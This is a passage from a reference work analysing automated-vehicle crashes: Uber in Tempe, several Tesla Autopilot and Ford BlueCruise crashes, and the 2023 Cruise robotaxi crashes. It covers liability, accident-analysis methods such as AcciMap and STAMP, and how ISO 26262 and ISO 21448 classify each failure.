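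Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil court ruled on liability in their case. According to *What's my role?*, by Ryan and colleagues, the company preferred to call the case "resolved" because it did not admit liability. They regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable when systems like Uber's hurt people.

Ryan and colleagues worry that the operator of an automated system can become a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for decisions that others built into the machine. To show where blame shifts this way, they diagram who was responsible for what and distinguish four meanings of "responsibility". A person can have a task (role), contribute to an outcome (causal), deserve praise or blame (moral), or face penalties or claims for compensation (legal).

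In their diagram of the Tempe crash, Ryan and colleagues assign the ADS causal responsibility for a late warning, but it cannot have moral or legal responsibility because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. The warning was late partly because of inadequate risk analysis at Uber, which left more of the burden on Vasquez. She was morally accountable for not monitoring the road and was the only party whose legal liability anyone tested. Ryan and colleagues record a causal contribution but no known legal duty for Uber's risk analysis, its safety culture and the disabled Volvo systems.

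This separates questions that the NTSB's single statement combines, but some of the verdicts are debatable. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture, yet suggest that its poor risk analysis may not have been voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver. That pressure may excuse an individual engineer, but it is a weak excuse for the company, which set its own deadlines. The diagrams also represent Uber as a single actor, because public documents do not show who made which decision.

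### Eight methods, one crash

The method an analyst uses affects which causes they find. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight accident analysis methods to the Tempe crash to find one that a future British road investigation body could use.

The most traditional method was fault tree analysis, which starts from the accident and works backwards through the events that combined to cause it. The tree for the Tempe crash has three main branches: Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver intervened too late. All three had to happen for the crash to occur, so the tree gives no reason to single out the driver. It treats the braking system as having failed, although Uber had switched it off.

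Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap, a chart that links decisions and events at every level from the equipment up to governments and international bodies. Theirs has 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. They also describe how California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no permits, after which Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test in Arizona. Unlike the NTSB's probable cause, this history helps explain why Uber was testing in a state that required so little of it.

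The comparison is a weaker guide to which method is best. Stanton and colleagues judged the methods partly against principles from Jens Rasmussen, whose work AcciMap is based on, and they acknowledge that AcciMap's high score is perhaps unsurprising. They also found little evidence on whether different analysts using the same method would reach the same results.

The analysts worked from the NTSB's preliminary report and news coverage, and some of their facts are wrong. For example, they describe the road as unlit, but police found five of the six nearby street lights working. They also state that SAE had no standards for road testing, although its guidelines had been out for three years. More importantly, their written analyses mention neither the discarded tracking history nor the one-second delay in braking. Their sources did not include these design decisions, so they could not have found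 them with any of the eight methods they used.

### Accidents as inadequate control

One of the eight methods, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), does not require a failed part to explain an accident. The engineer Nancy Leveson introduced it in 2004. It treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe if it stays within certain constraints, such as "the car must not keep driving towards a person in its path". Controllers, which can be programs, drivers, managers or government agencies, enforce these constraints and need feedback about what they are controlling. An accident happens when a constraint is missing or the controllers do not enforce it.

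CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies this model to past accidents. The analyst draws the hierarchy of controllers and identifies the hazards and the flaws in control. The flaws can be commands that do not enforce the constraint, that arrive late, or that the equipment does not carry out. They can also be missing or wrong feedback. The analyst then asks how each unsafe action came about and suggests remedies.

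Stanton and colleagues found flaws at every level in Tempe, and thought they mainly involved control rather than feedback. The NTSB's final report gives reason to revise that conclusion. The table is this reference's own application of the model to the facts in that report.

| Controller | Inadequate control | Inadequate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | Withheld braking for a second, then slowed the car gently | Discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her classification changed |
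| Vehicle operator | Did not brake before impact | Received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | Disabled Volvo's systems and removed the second operator | Rarely reviewed videos of operators |
| Arizona | Required no approval for tests with an operator in the car | Received no safety plan from Uber |
| NHTSA | Had no safety standards for ADSs | Made safety reports voluntary and did not evaluate them |

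Feedback was poor at every level. Uber's managers had little information about the operator, who had just as little about the software's planned actions.

In this model, Uber's braking rule needs no special treatment because the rule did not enforce the constraint, and neither the engineers' intent nor the specification changes that. The same is true of the staffing decision, which fits poorly in ISO 21448.

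Stanton and colleagues point out that drawing the model's control structure takes time and expertise, and that real organisations are not always arranged in a hierarchy. Uber and Volvo, for instance, had to agree on which braking system would be active, and neither was in charge of the other. Hindsight also makes it easy to conclude after any accident that control was inadequate, much as a wide reading of "design intent" turns every crash into a malfunction. The model is more useful for showing where control was weak than for proving that control was weak.

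### Pressure inside the company

A diagram of controls shows that Uber removed safeguards but not why. Macrae looked for the reasons in 48 public documents, including investigation files, Uber's safety reviews and press reports based on accounts from company insiders. He sorted what he found into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could learn) and cultural.

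The epistemic and cultural material adds most to the NTSB's account. In the month before the crash, Uber's test cars were reportedly damaged almost every other day. Some serious near misses went unreviewed for several days, and an experienced manager had complained that the company lacked the resources to analyse all the fleet's incidents. Staff who thought the cars were unsafe had no authority to halt testing. Managers wanted the cars to drive more miles autonomously, which reportedly influenced the change to a single operator. Uber aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018.

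Macrae's sources also suggest possible motives for the braking rules. In November 2017, Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it removed the system's ability to brake hard in an emergency. This gives some support to the argument by Vasquez's lawyers that Uber had put comfort before safety. But Uber reportedly also justified the change on safety grounds, because sudden manoeuvres could surprise other road users. Both motives may have been real. The evidence for them comes from journalists' sources, not sworn testimony.

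Macrae's categories help show how the causes reinforced each other. A belief that people can stay vigilant for hours made it seem reasonable both to design a car that depended on vigilance and not to check whether the operator was watching. However, he derived the categories from this one crash, so their fit with it doesn't show that they apply more widely. He calls the framework provisional, and only studies of other crashes could show whether the same patterns recur.

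## Do driver-assistance crashes show the same pattern?

Six production-car crashes that the NTSB investigated resemble the one in Tempe, so the pattern is not limited to prototypes with unfinished software like the Tempe car. Four of the six involved Teslas running Autopilot, between 2016 and 2019, and two involved Fords running BlueCruise, in 2024. In all six, the car hit a large object without braking while the driver was not paying attention, and investigators found no broken part in the car that explained the crash.

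Uber intended its software to do all the driving eventually, but Autopilot and BlueCruise are driver-assistance systems, Level 2 on the SAE scale. They combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for slower vehicles ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The cars also have a collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a last resort.

### Trucks crossing the road

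On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The Tesla went under the trailer at 74 mph, which sheared off its roof and killed its driver. The weather was clear, and according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond.

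The Tesla's driver did nothing to avoid the crash, and NHTSA found that the car's AEB gave no warning. Autopilot did not identify the truck as an obstacle and was not designed to. AEB systems of that period were meant to prevent rear-end collisions. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its AEB was designed to brake for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016. Electrek summarized the NTSB's position in the headline *Tesla Autopilot ‘functioned as designed’ but ‘played a role’*.

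Autopilot monitored driver engagement by sensing force on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Above 45 mph, it could take one to five minutes to give its first warning.

The road was also unsuitable. Tesla said in its manual that the steering function was for "highways and limited-access roads", meaning roads that vehicles join and leave by ramps, but the highway near Williston had junctions and private driveways. The software did not check for this. It classed the highway as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph there.

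The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

Almost the same crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A Tesla Model 3 travelling at about 69 mph hit the side of a trailer crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds. Neither Autopilot nor AEB responded to the truck. In its 2020 report, the NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It also cited as contributing factors a design that let the driver disengage from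 driving, Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to check that manufacturers set such limits.

### A fire engine and a barrier

The other two Tesla crashes happened on motorways without crossing traffic. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Model S was following another vehicle in slow traffic when that vehicle changed lanes, revealing a fire engine parked at the scene of an earlier accident. With nothing moving ahead of it, the Tesla sped up towards its set speed and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The collision warning came half a second before impact, and AEB did not activate. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for more than three minutes. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it against Tesla's instructions, and a design that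 let him disengage from driving.

Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X approached a point where an exit lane split off to the left. Autopilot steered out of its lane into the widening strip of road between the two routes. It was no longer following another vehicle, and it accelerated from 62 to 71 mph towards a concrete barrier. The car gave no warning and did not brake. The driver, who died, had probably been playing a game on his phone.

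The Mountain View crash stands out because Autopilot steered the car towards the danger rather than just failing to respond to it. The NTSB listed this steering first in its probable cause, attributing it to "system limitations", and then cited the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

### Two Fords at highway speed

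*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's latest report on Ford, covers two Mustang Mach-E crashes that happened eight days apart. Ford's BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways that the company has mapped and approved, while a camera tracks their eyes.

In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds away at that speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver had swerved around the Honda shortly before.

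The Ford's driver was looking for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and spent the rest looking at the screen in the centre of the dashboard. Ford's system issued an alert after five seconds of looking away, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the timer. It therefore classed him as attentive up to the impact, although it had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before it.

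On 3 March, just after three in the morning, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through Philadelphia roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Ahead, a driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. The Mach-E hit the Elantra, and the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died.

This car recorded what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, it was tracking a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then detected nothing until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead. It rated its confidence in this detection 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and AEB required a rating of 5. The camera never detected a threat, so the detection probably came from the radar. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

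Lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped much by then. Even if the car had braked instantly at 1 g, it would have lost only about 11 mph over those 15 metres and hit the Elantra at 61 mph. As in Tempe, late recognition mattered more than the braking rule.

The driver's eyes had pointed forward for the last five seconds before the crash, and Ford's system rated her attentive with high confidence. But an image from its camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit.

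The NTSB attributed both crashes to the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also because of impairment. In San Antonio, it listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed management system properly with BlueCruise, but not the lack of automatic braking.

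### Why the systems ignore stationary objects

Car radar is good at measuring how fast an object is getting closer. A slower-moving car ahead stands out because it approaches more slowly than the road and the fixed objects beside it. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as a road sign or a bridge, and a radar that cannot place objects precisely may mistake one for the other. A trailer crossing at a right angle is also hard to tell apart from fixed objects, because hardly any of its movement is towards or away from the radar. The car therefore needs its camera to confirm what the radar has found, but a camera system developed to recognise the backs of vehicles may not recognise the side of a trailer.

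Speed makes this harder because the system has to decide from further away. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph but 70 metres from 75 mph. When Ford built these cars, the two main US programmes tested AEB against a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph. The Mach-E did well in those tests, but they showed little about how it would behave at three times the speed.

Ford dealt with uncertain detections in two ways. AEB would not brake unless the radar and camera together gave the highest level of confidence. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not slow for any vehicle it had never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it worried about mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge supports for vehicles, and about the effect of sudden braking on the traffic behind. Uber had given much the same reason for action suppression.

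An invented example shows why this concern is reasonable. Suppose that a fleet of cars encounters 100,000 harmless objects that might be stopped vehicles, and 20 real stopped vehicles. Each false braking has a one in a thousand chance of causing a crash. Each real vehicle that the system misses causes a crash only if the driver misses it too, which has probability *p*. With *F* false brakings and *M* missed vehicles, the expected number of crashes is

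$$C = \frac{F}{1000} + Mp$$

| Confidence needed to brake | False brakings (*F*) | Stopped vehicles missed (*M*) | Crashes if *p* = 2% | Crashes if *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 500 | 6 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| High | 10 | 14 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

Real stopped vehicles are so rare that most braking is false even at the high threshold, where the system brakes correctly 6 times and falsely 10 times. With attentive drivers, who miss 2% of the vehicles, the high threshold is still the safest because the drivers catch nearly every vehicle the system doesn't brake for. With drivers who miss 30%, the high threshold leads to almost twice as many crashes as the medium one. The two thresholds are equally safe when *p* is about 6%.

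In this example, a designer cannot choose the best threshold without knowing how attentive drivers will be. Drivers tend to pay less attention when a Level 2 system is on, so a manufacturer could choose a threshold that is right for people driving without the system but too strict for people using it.

### Failed parts and design domains

The table sorts the crashes by whether a part failed, whether the car was outside the conditions its maker had specified for the system, and whether the system allowed its use there. It includes the Tempe crash for comparison.

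| Crash | Did a part of the car fail? | Outside the stated design domain? | Did the system allow use there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | None found | No | Yes |
| Williston, 2016 | None found | Yes, the road had crossing traffic | Yes |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | None found | Yes, the road had crossing traffic | Yes |
| Culver City, 2018 | None found | Not by type of road | Yes |
| Mountain View, 2018 | None found, but the steering error is hard to classify | Not by type of road | Yes |
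| San Antonio, 2024 | None found, but a module recorded nothing | No | Yes |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | None found | No, although there were roadworks | Yes |

The results in the last column were almost certain, since a system has to be on to be involved in a crash of this kind. The column is informative only for Williston and Delray Beach, where the software did not enforce a limit the manufacturer had stated. If the software had checked the type of road, Autopilot might not have been in use in those two crashes, though an inattentive driver could still have hit the truck.

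Such a check would not have helped in the other four production-car crashes, because they happened on roads of the intended type. In each, the system could not handle an obstacle or the road layout. Ford's design domain included hands-off driving on motorways at up to 80 mph, but Ford did not expect automatic emergency braking of that generation to recognise a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Because vehicles sometimes stop on motorways at night, a design domain defined by roads and speeds can include situations that the system is not designed to handle.

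In two of the crashes, it is less clear that nothing failed. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded the sensor detections and camera images saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car still had some power afterwards, because its hazard lights were flashing. The NTSB could not determine why the recording failed. Data from other modules showed that AEB was switched on and that the car never requested it, but nobody knows whether the radar or camera detected the Honda. The module that saved nothing also processed data for the driver-assistance systems, so a fault in it before the crash is hard to rule out, although there is no evidence of one.

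In Mountain View, one part of the road had failed, a crash cushion in front of the barrier that was damaged in an earlier collision and that the authorities had not repaired. The NTSB found that this made the driver's injuries worse but did not cause the crash. The lane markings were also worn, which may help explain why Autopilot left its lane, but a system that relies on lane markings has to work when they are worn. Under ISO 26262, the steering error is as hard to judge as the unstable classification in Tempe, and for the same reason.

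The wide reading of "design intent" produced a malfunction for Tempe, but even that reading may not produce one for the other crashes. A Level 2 system is meant only to help a driver who is watching the road, and ignoring a stopped vehicle at 75 mph may be consistent with that purpose. ISO 21448 fits these crashes better. Under that standard, Ford's 65 mph rule would be an insufficiency of specification, and the weak detection in Philadelphia would be a performance insufficiency.

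### "The driver is responsible"

The manufacturers mainly reply that they tell drivers to supervise. Tesla's manual called its steering function "a hands-on feature", and the company told the NTSB that limits on the design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is appropriate to use them. After the 2026 report, Ford stressed that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by the local station KTVZ. Ford also says the system is not fully autonomous and monitors whether drivers are paying attention, Newsday reports.

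This reply has some merit. Other drivers avoided the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and an attentive Tesla driver near Williston would have had time to brake. Drivers can also cause crashes that have nothing to do with a system's limits. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

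The reply is weaker where manufacturers did not tell drivers about a system's limits. Ford's manual warned that AEB might work less well at night, but did not specifically mention its difficulty with stationary vehicles or say that cruise control would not respond to them above 65 mph. It said that the car could detect both moving and stationary vehicles up to its maximum speed. A driver who had read the whole manual could reasonably have expected the car to brake.

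The NTSB argues that instructions are not enough and that the system itself has to restrict where people use it and check that they are watching. After Williston, it asked six manufacturers to build in limits on use and to find a better way of measuring attention than force on the steering wheel. Ford was not among them because it did not yet sell such a system. Its later system, BlueCruise, allowed hands-free driving only on approved roads and used a camera to follow the driver's eyes. The NTSB praised both features.

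Two fatal crashes happened anyway, which suggests that having these safeguards matters less than how well they work. The European safety rating programme Euro NCAP sets stricter criteria for its top ratings. They require an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds instead of five, and another when short glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two full seconds. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road were all too short to reset it. The criteria also include detecting a phone held near the top of the wheel, as in the Philadelphia crash.

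The NTSB therefore asked NHTSA to require better monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. Shepardson reports that board member Thomas Chapman accused the regulator of a "lack of leadership". The NTSB also wants Ford to prevent drivers from switching off AEB while BlueCruise is on, and to set tighter speed tolerances. Ford's optional speed assistance would have let the Philadelphia driver go 20 mph over the limit, to 65 mph. Above that speed, the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles.

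Better monitoring still depends on people doing a job they do badly, and a camera cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. The safety benefit that would justify this reliance on drivers is also uncertain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars from two manufacturers with and without Level 2 systems, and found no reduction in crash rates beyond what features such as AEB already achieved. The NTSB cites this as evidence that Level 2 is more a convenience than a safety feature. The study used models from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

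The alternative is to make the car respond to more obstacles. A federal rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires AEB to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if a car that just met the 62 mph requirement had started braking at the same distance in San Antonio, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to the study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. However, the rule's tests with other vehicles cover only rear-end situations, so the rule does not require a car to brake for a truck crossing the road, as in Williston and Delray Beach.

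## What do the Cruise robotaxi crashes of 2023 add when no one is supervising?

In Tempe and in the six driver-assistance crashes, investigators could point to an inattentive person behind the wheel. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, so its crashes show what problems remain when no driver is there to be inattentive. Two of its crashes in 2023 led to recalls. In March a Cruise car ran into the back of a bus, and in October another hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road.

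The October crash is the better documented. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) published the analysis with large parts blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's timings with those in a law firm's report on Cruise's response. One weakness of this evidence is that Exponent relied on data from Cruise, its client. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford's law school, also describes Exponent as "known for working with defendants".

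### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both started across the junction. On the far side, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver later fled.

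The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software starts to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) from the point of impact |
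| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Impact |
| +0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | – | The car moves off with her underneath |
| +5.8 | – | The car's monitoring system detects a mismatch between its wheels |
| +8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

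Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the day after the crash. The law firm Cruise hired concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging but had not pointed the dragging out. It found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone.

### Was there time to brake?

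The software detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on. It correctly predicted that she would clear the car's lane, but the car accelerated while she was still in it, which left less time to react if anything else went wrong. Koopman argues that accelerating at that point may have broken California's traffic rules, which require drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep that person safe.

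By 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path with the Cruise car's own but never checked whether the two might collide with each other. When they collided, the Cruise car kept its speed for about another second and then sped up slightly.

Exponent concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to square with the firm's own braking calculation, which allows for the delay in the brakes. According to that calculation, the car would have missed her if the software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact. Counting from the Nissan's collision, the software therefore had

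$$2.9 - 0.78 \approx 2.1 \text{ seconds}$$

to respond.

Exponent also judges that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It adds a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds to a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which exceeds the 2.9 seconds available. But braking also delays the car's arrival, so the sum overstates the difficulty. A driver would have had 2.1 seconds to start braking, so the quickest in Exponent's range could just have stopped in time, though most could not.

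A car that reacted only when she landed in the lane would have had to brake at that instant. The software took about half a second, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. It did avoid one of the faults in Uber's design. Although it no longer classified her as a pedestrian, it braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it, and how severe the impact seemed. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a large object as a person, so losing the "pedestrian" label did not affect the response, but the side of the impact did. A frontal collision with a person triggered an emergency stop, while a side impact triggered a milder "outermost lane stop", which allowed the car to pull over before stopping.

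The software used the object's tracked position just before impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was so low and close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

The car could still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

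Remote staff started watching only after the car had moved off. Koopman calculates that contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. According to a Cruise employee's notes of interviews with them, one saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, apparently on a slightly delayed feed, and another saw the car already pulling over. The car was not designed to wait for them. Koopman thinks it should have been, and that no car should move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

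Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have found out what the car had hit before driving on. So although taking away the driver eliminated one source of inattention, it also removed the person most likely to prevent the dragging.

### What finally stopped it

Exponent found no evidence that a reported hardware failure or software fault had contributed to the crash. On the morning of 2 October the car had signalled that its right front camera needed recalibration, but technicians cleaned the sensors, and tests confirmed that the problem was solved. As in Tempe, the lack of reported faults shows only that the monitoring system detected none.

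Cruise's system for detecting malfunctions did help after the impact. It continuously checked the car's critical hardware and software. When it detected a malfunction, the car entered a "degraded state", which could mean anything from finishing the day's work to stopping in the lane. With the pedestrian caught underneath, the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the mismatch built up until the car entered a degraded state and stopped.

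The monitoring system misclassified the effect of a trapped person as a malfunction of the car. This error probably spared her worse injuries. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that the car might otherwise have driven up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a full block looking for a place to pull over. Koopman adds that the stop was less immediate than Exponent's description suggests. It took three seconds, which fits Cruise's definition of a state in which the car slows gradually.

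### A safety manoeuvre that did harm

Cruise had designed the pullover as a safety measure. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Regulators Shut Down Cruise Autonomous Vehicles Operating in San Francisco After Accidents* (2023), the company said its cars perform a manoeuvre after a collision to minimise safety risks. It called this "achieving a minimal risk condition" and said California required it.

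The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. SAE International uses it for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash. As Koopman points out, the definition does not guarantee that this state carries the least risk available. It also includes little about the risk of reaching that state. The Cruise car was already stationary at the edge of the road, and its attempt to reach a better position caused the harm.

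Pulling over has advantages, because another vehicle can hit a car that stops in traffic, and a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with San Francisco's emergency services, a figure that later rose to 74. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis could have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly after a collision. If so, the rule resembles Uber's action suppression, because it protected against a common problem but made a rarer one worse.

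Whether moving is safer than staying depends mostly on the chance that someone is under the car or close beside it. That is very unlikely after a scrape with another vehicle, but far more likely after the car has hit something that its software treats as a person and has then lost track of it. Cruise's rule relied instead on which side of the car was hit, which the software could not reliably determine when a person was lying right in front of the car.

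### Did the car malfunction?

Cruise's staff initially described the car's behaviour as correct. They wrote in talking points the next morning that they had "not identified a fault in AV response", and notes from the same discussion called a pullover the "design response" to a minor collision.

Under ISO 26262, the case for calling the Cruise crash a malfunction is stronger than it was for Tempe, even on the narrow reading, which equates design intent with the specification. Uber's rules prescribed the dangerous behaviour, whereas Cruise's rules prescribed the right behaviour for the crash that actually happened. Because the impact was frontal, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Even a side impact would not have required it to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. By moving, the car departed from its specified response.

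An engineer could reply that the requirement was about the software's estimate of the impact, not the impact itself. If the specification read "when the collision detector reports a side impact, pull over", the car complied. Requirements for a whole vehicle usually describe events on the road, while requirements for its parts describe signals, and specifications usually contain both. The published version of Exponent's report does not include the wording needed to determine which kind applied here.

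The map raises a separate difficulty because a wrong label has the same effect on every car that uses the map, much like a systematic fault. Exponent did not count the wrong label as a software fault, but Koopman and Widen treat the item as the vehicle plus the infrastructure that supports it while it runs, which could include the map. If the map is included, a component was faulty, and the October crash is a less clear example than Tempe of a crash without a component fault. Koopman himself emphasizes that map errors are inevitable, so a system that cannot cope with them has a weakness whether or not a particular label is wrong.

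ISO 21448, which covers poor specifications and technical limits, applies easily to most of the crash. The triggering condition was a person low on the ground directly in front of the car. The Nissan put her there, but a person could also have ended up there by falling.

| Element | ISO 26262, narrow reading | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction to the collision in the next lane | No malfunction, unless a requirement covered it | Insufficiency of specification |
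| Frontal impact registered as a side impact | Disputed; depends on how accurate the specification required the detector to be | Performance insufficiency |
| Pullover without checking for a person underneath | No malfunction | Insufficiency of specification |
| Mislabelled lane edge | Possible systematic fault | Inability to cope with map errors is an insufficiency |

Counting the pullover as a malfunction would not have guaranteed strict treatment under ISO 26262. On the grading scheme that Schildbach describes, the severity is 3 and, with nobody in the car to intervene, so is the controllability grade. But a person rarely lies directly in front of a car that has just stopped, so engineers might grade exposure at 1. The total would be

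$$3 + 1 + 3 = 7$$

which gives only level A. The rarity of the situation would offset the absence of a driver.

### The bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Nobody was hurt, so the crash caused no harm in the ISO sense, although the same behaviour at a higher speed could have injured someone.

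Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions that had to coincide. The software first had to detect both sections of the bus. The rear section then had to hide the front one completely, which happened as the bus pulled out from a stop into the car's lane. Within a few seconds, the bus had to slow down close to the car. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late, even though the rear section was slowing in full view.

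The software's model of the bus was partly reasonable, because the two joined sections do move together. But the sensors could still measure only the rear section, and if that was slowing, the front had to be slowing too. The software instead predicted the rear section's movement from an outdated forecast for the hidden front section.

It isn't certain that this was a software error, though Claims Journal (2023) reported it as one and a recall database lists it under the title *Ads software error may cause crash*. Cruise traced the behaviour to a software release of 12 January 2023 and had replaced that release throughout the fleet two days after the crash. Both facts are consistent with a coding mistake, but they are also consistent with a badly chosen rule, which a new release can introduce just as easily and engineers can sometimes rewrite just as fast.

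A performance limit is the weakest explanation. No sensor can see through a bus to its front section, but the rear section alone gave the car all the information it needed to brake.

A missing requirement best fits Cruise's account. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* calls the cause a "unique error", but describes a program that consistently applied its method for articulated vehicles. The method apparently lacked a rule for when part of such a vehicle disappears from view. That gap is an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448, and not a malfunction under the narrow reading of ISO 26262.

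Engineers could still reasonably disagree about whether the crash was a malfunction, because that depends on documents Cruise has not published. The recall report lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". If a requirement said that the car must respond to the nearest visible part of any vehicle ahead, the program violated it and the crash was a malfunction. If the specification said only to predict the movement of articulated vehicles as connected sections, the program complied. On the wide reading, which equates design intent with purpose, the crash was a malfunction in either case, since Cruise says it does not expect its cars to hit the back of a bus "under any conditions".

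In the bus crash, Cruise's software let old information about the front section override better, newer information about the rear. This also complicates a lesson suggested by Tempe and the October crash, that software should retain information about objects for longer. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded earlier observations too readily, and in October Cruise's software lost a pedestrian who had been a few feet away.

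### What the recalls fixed

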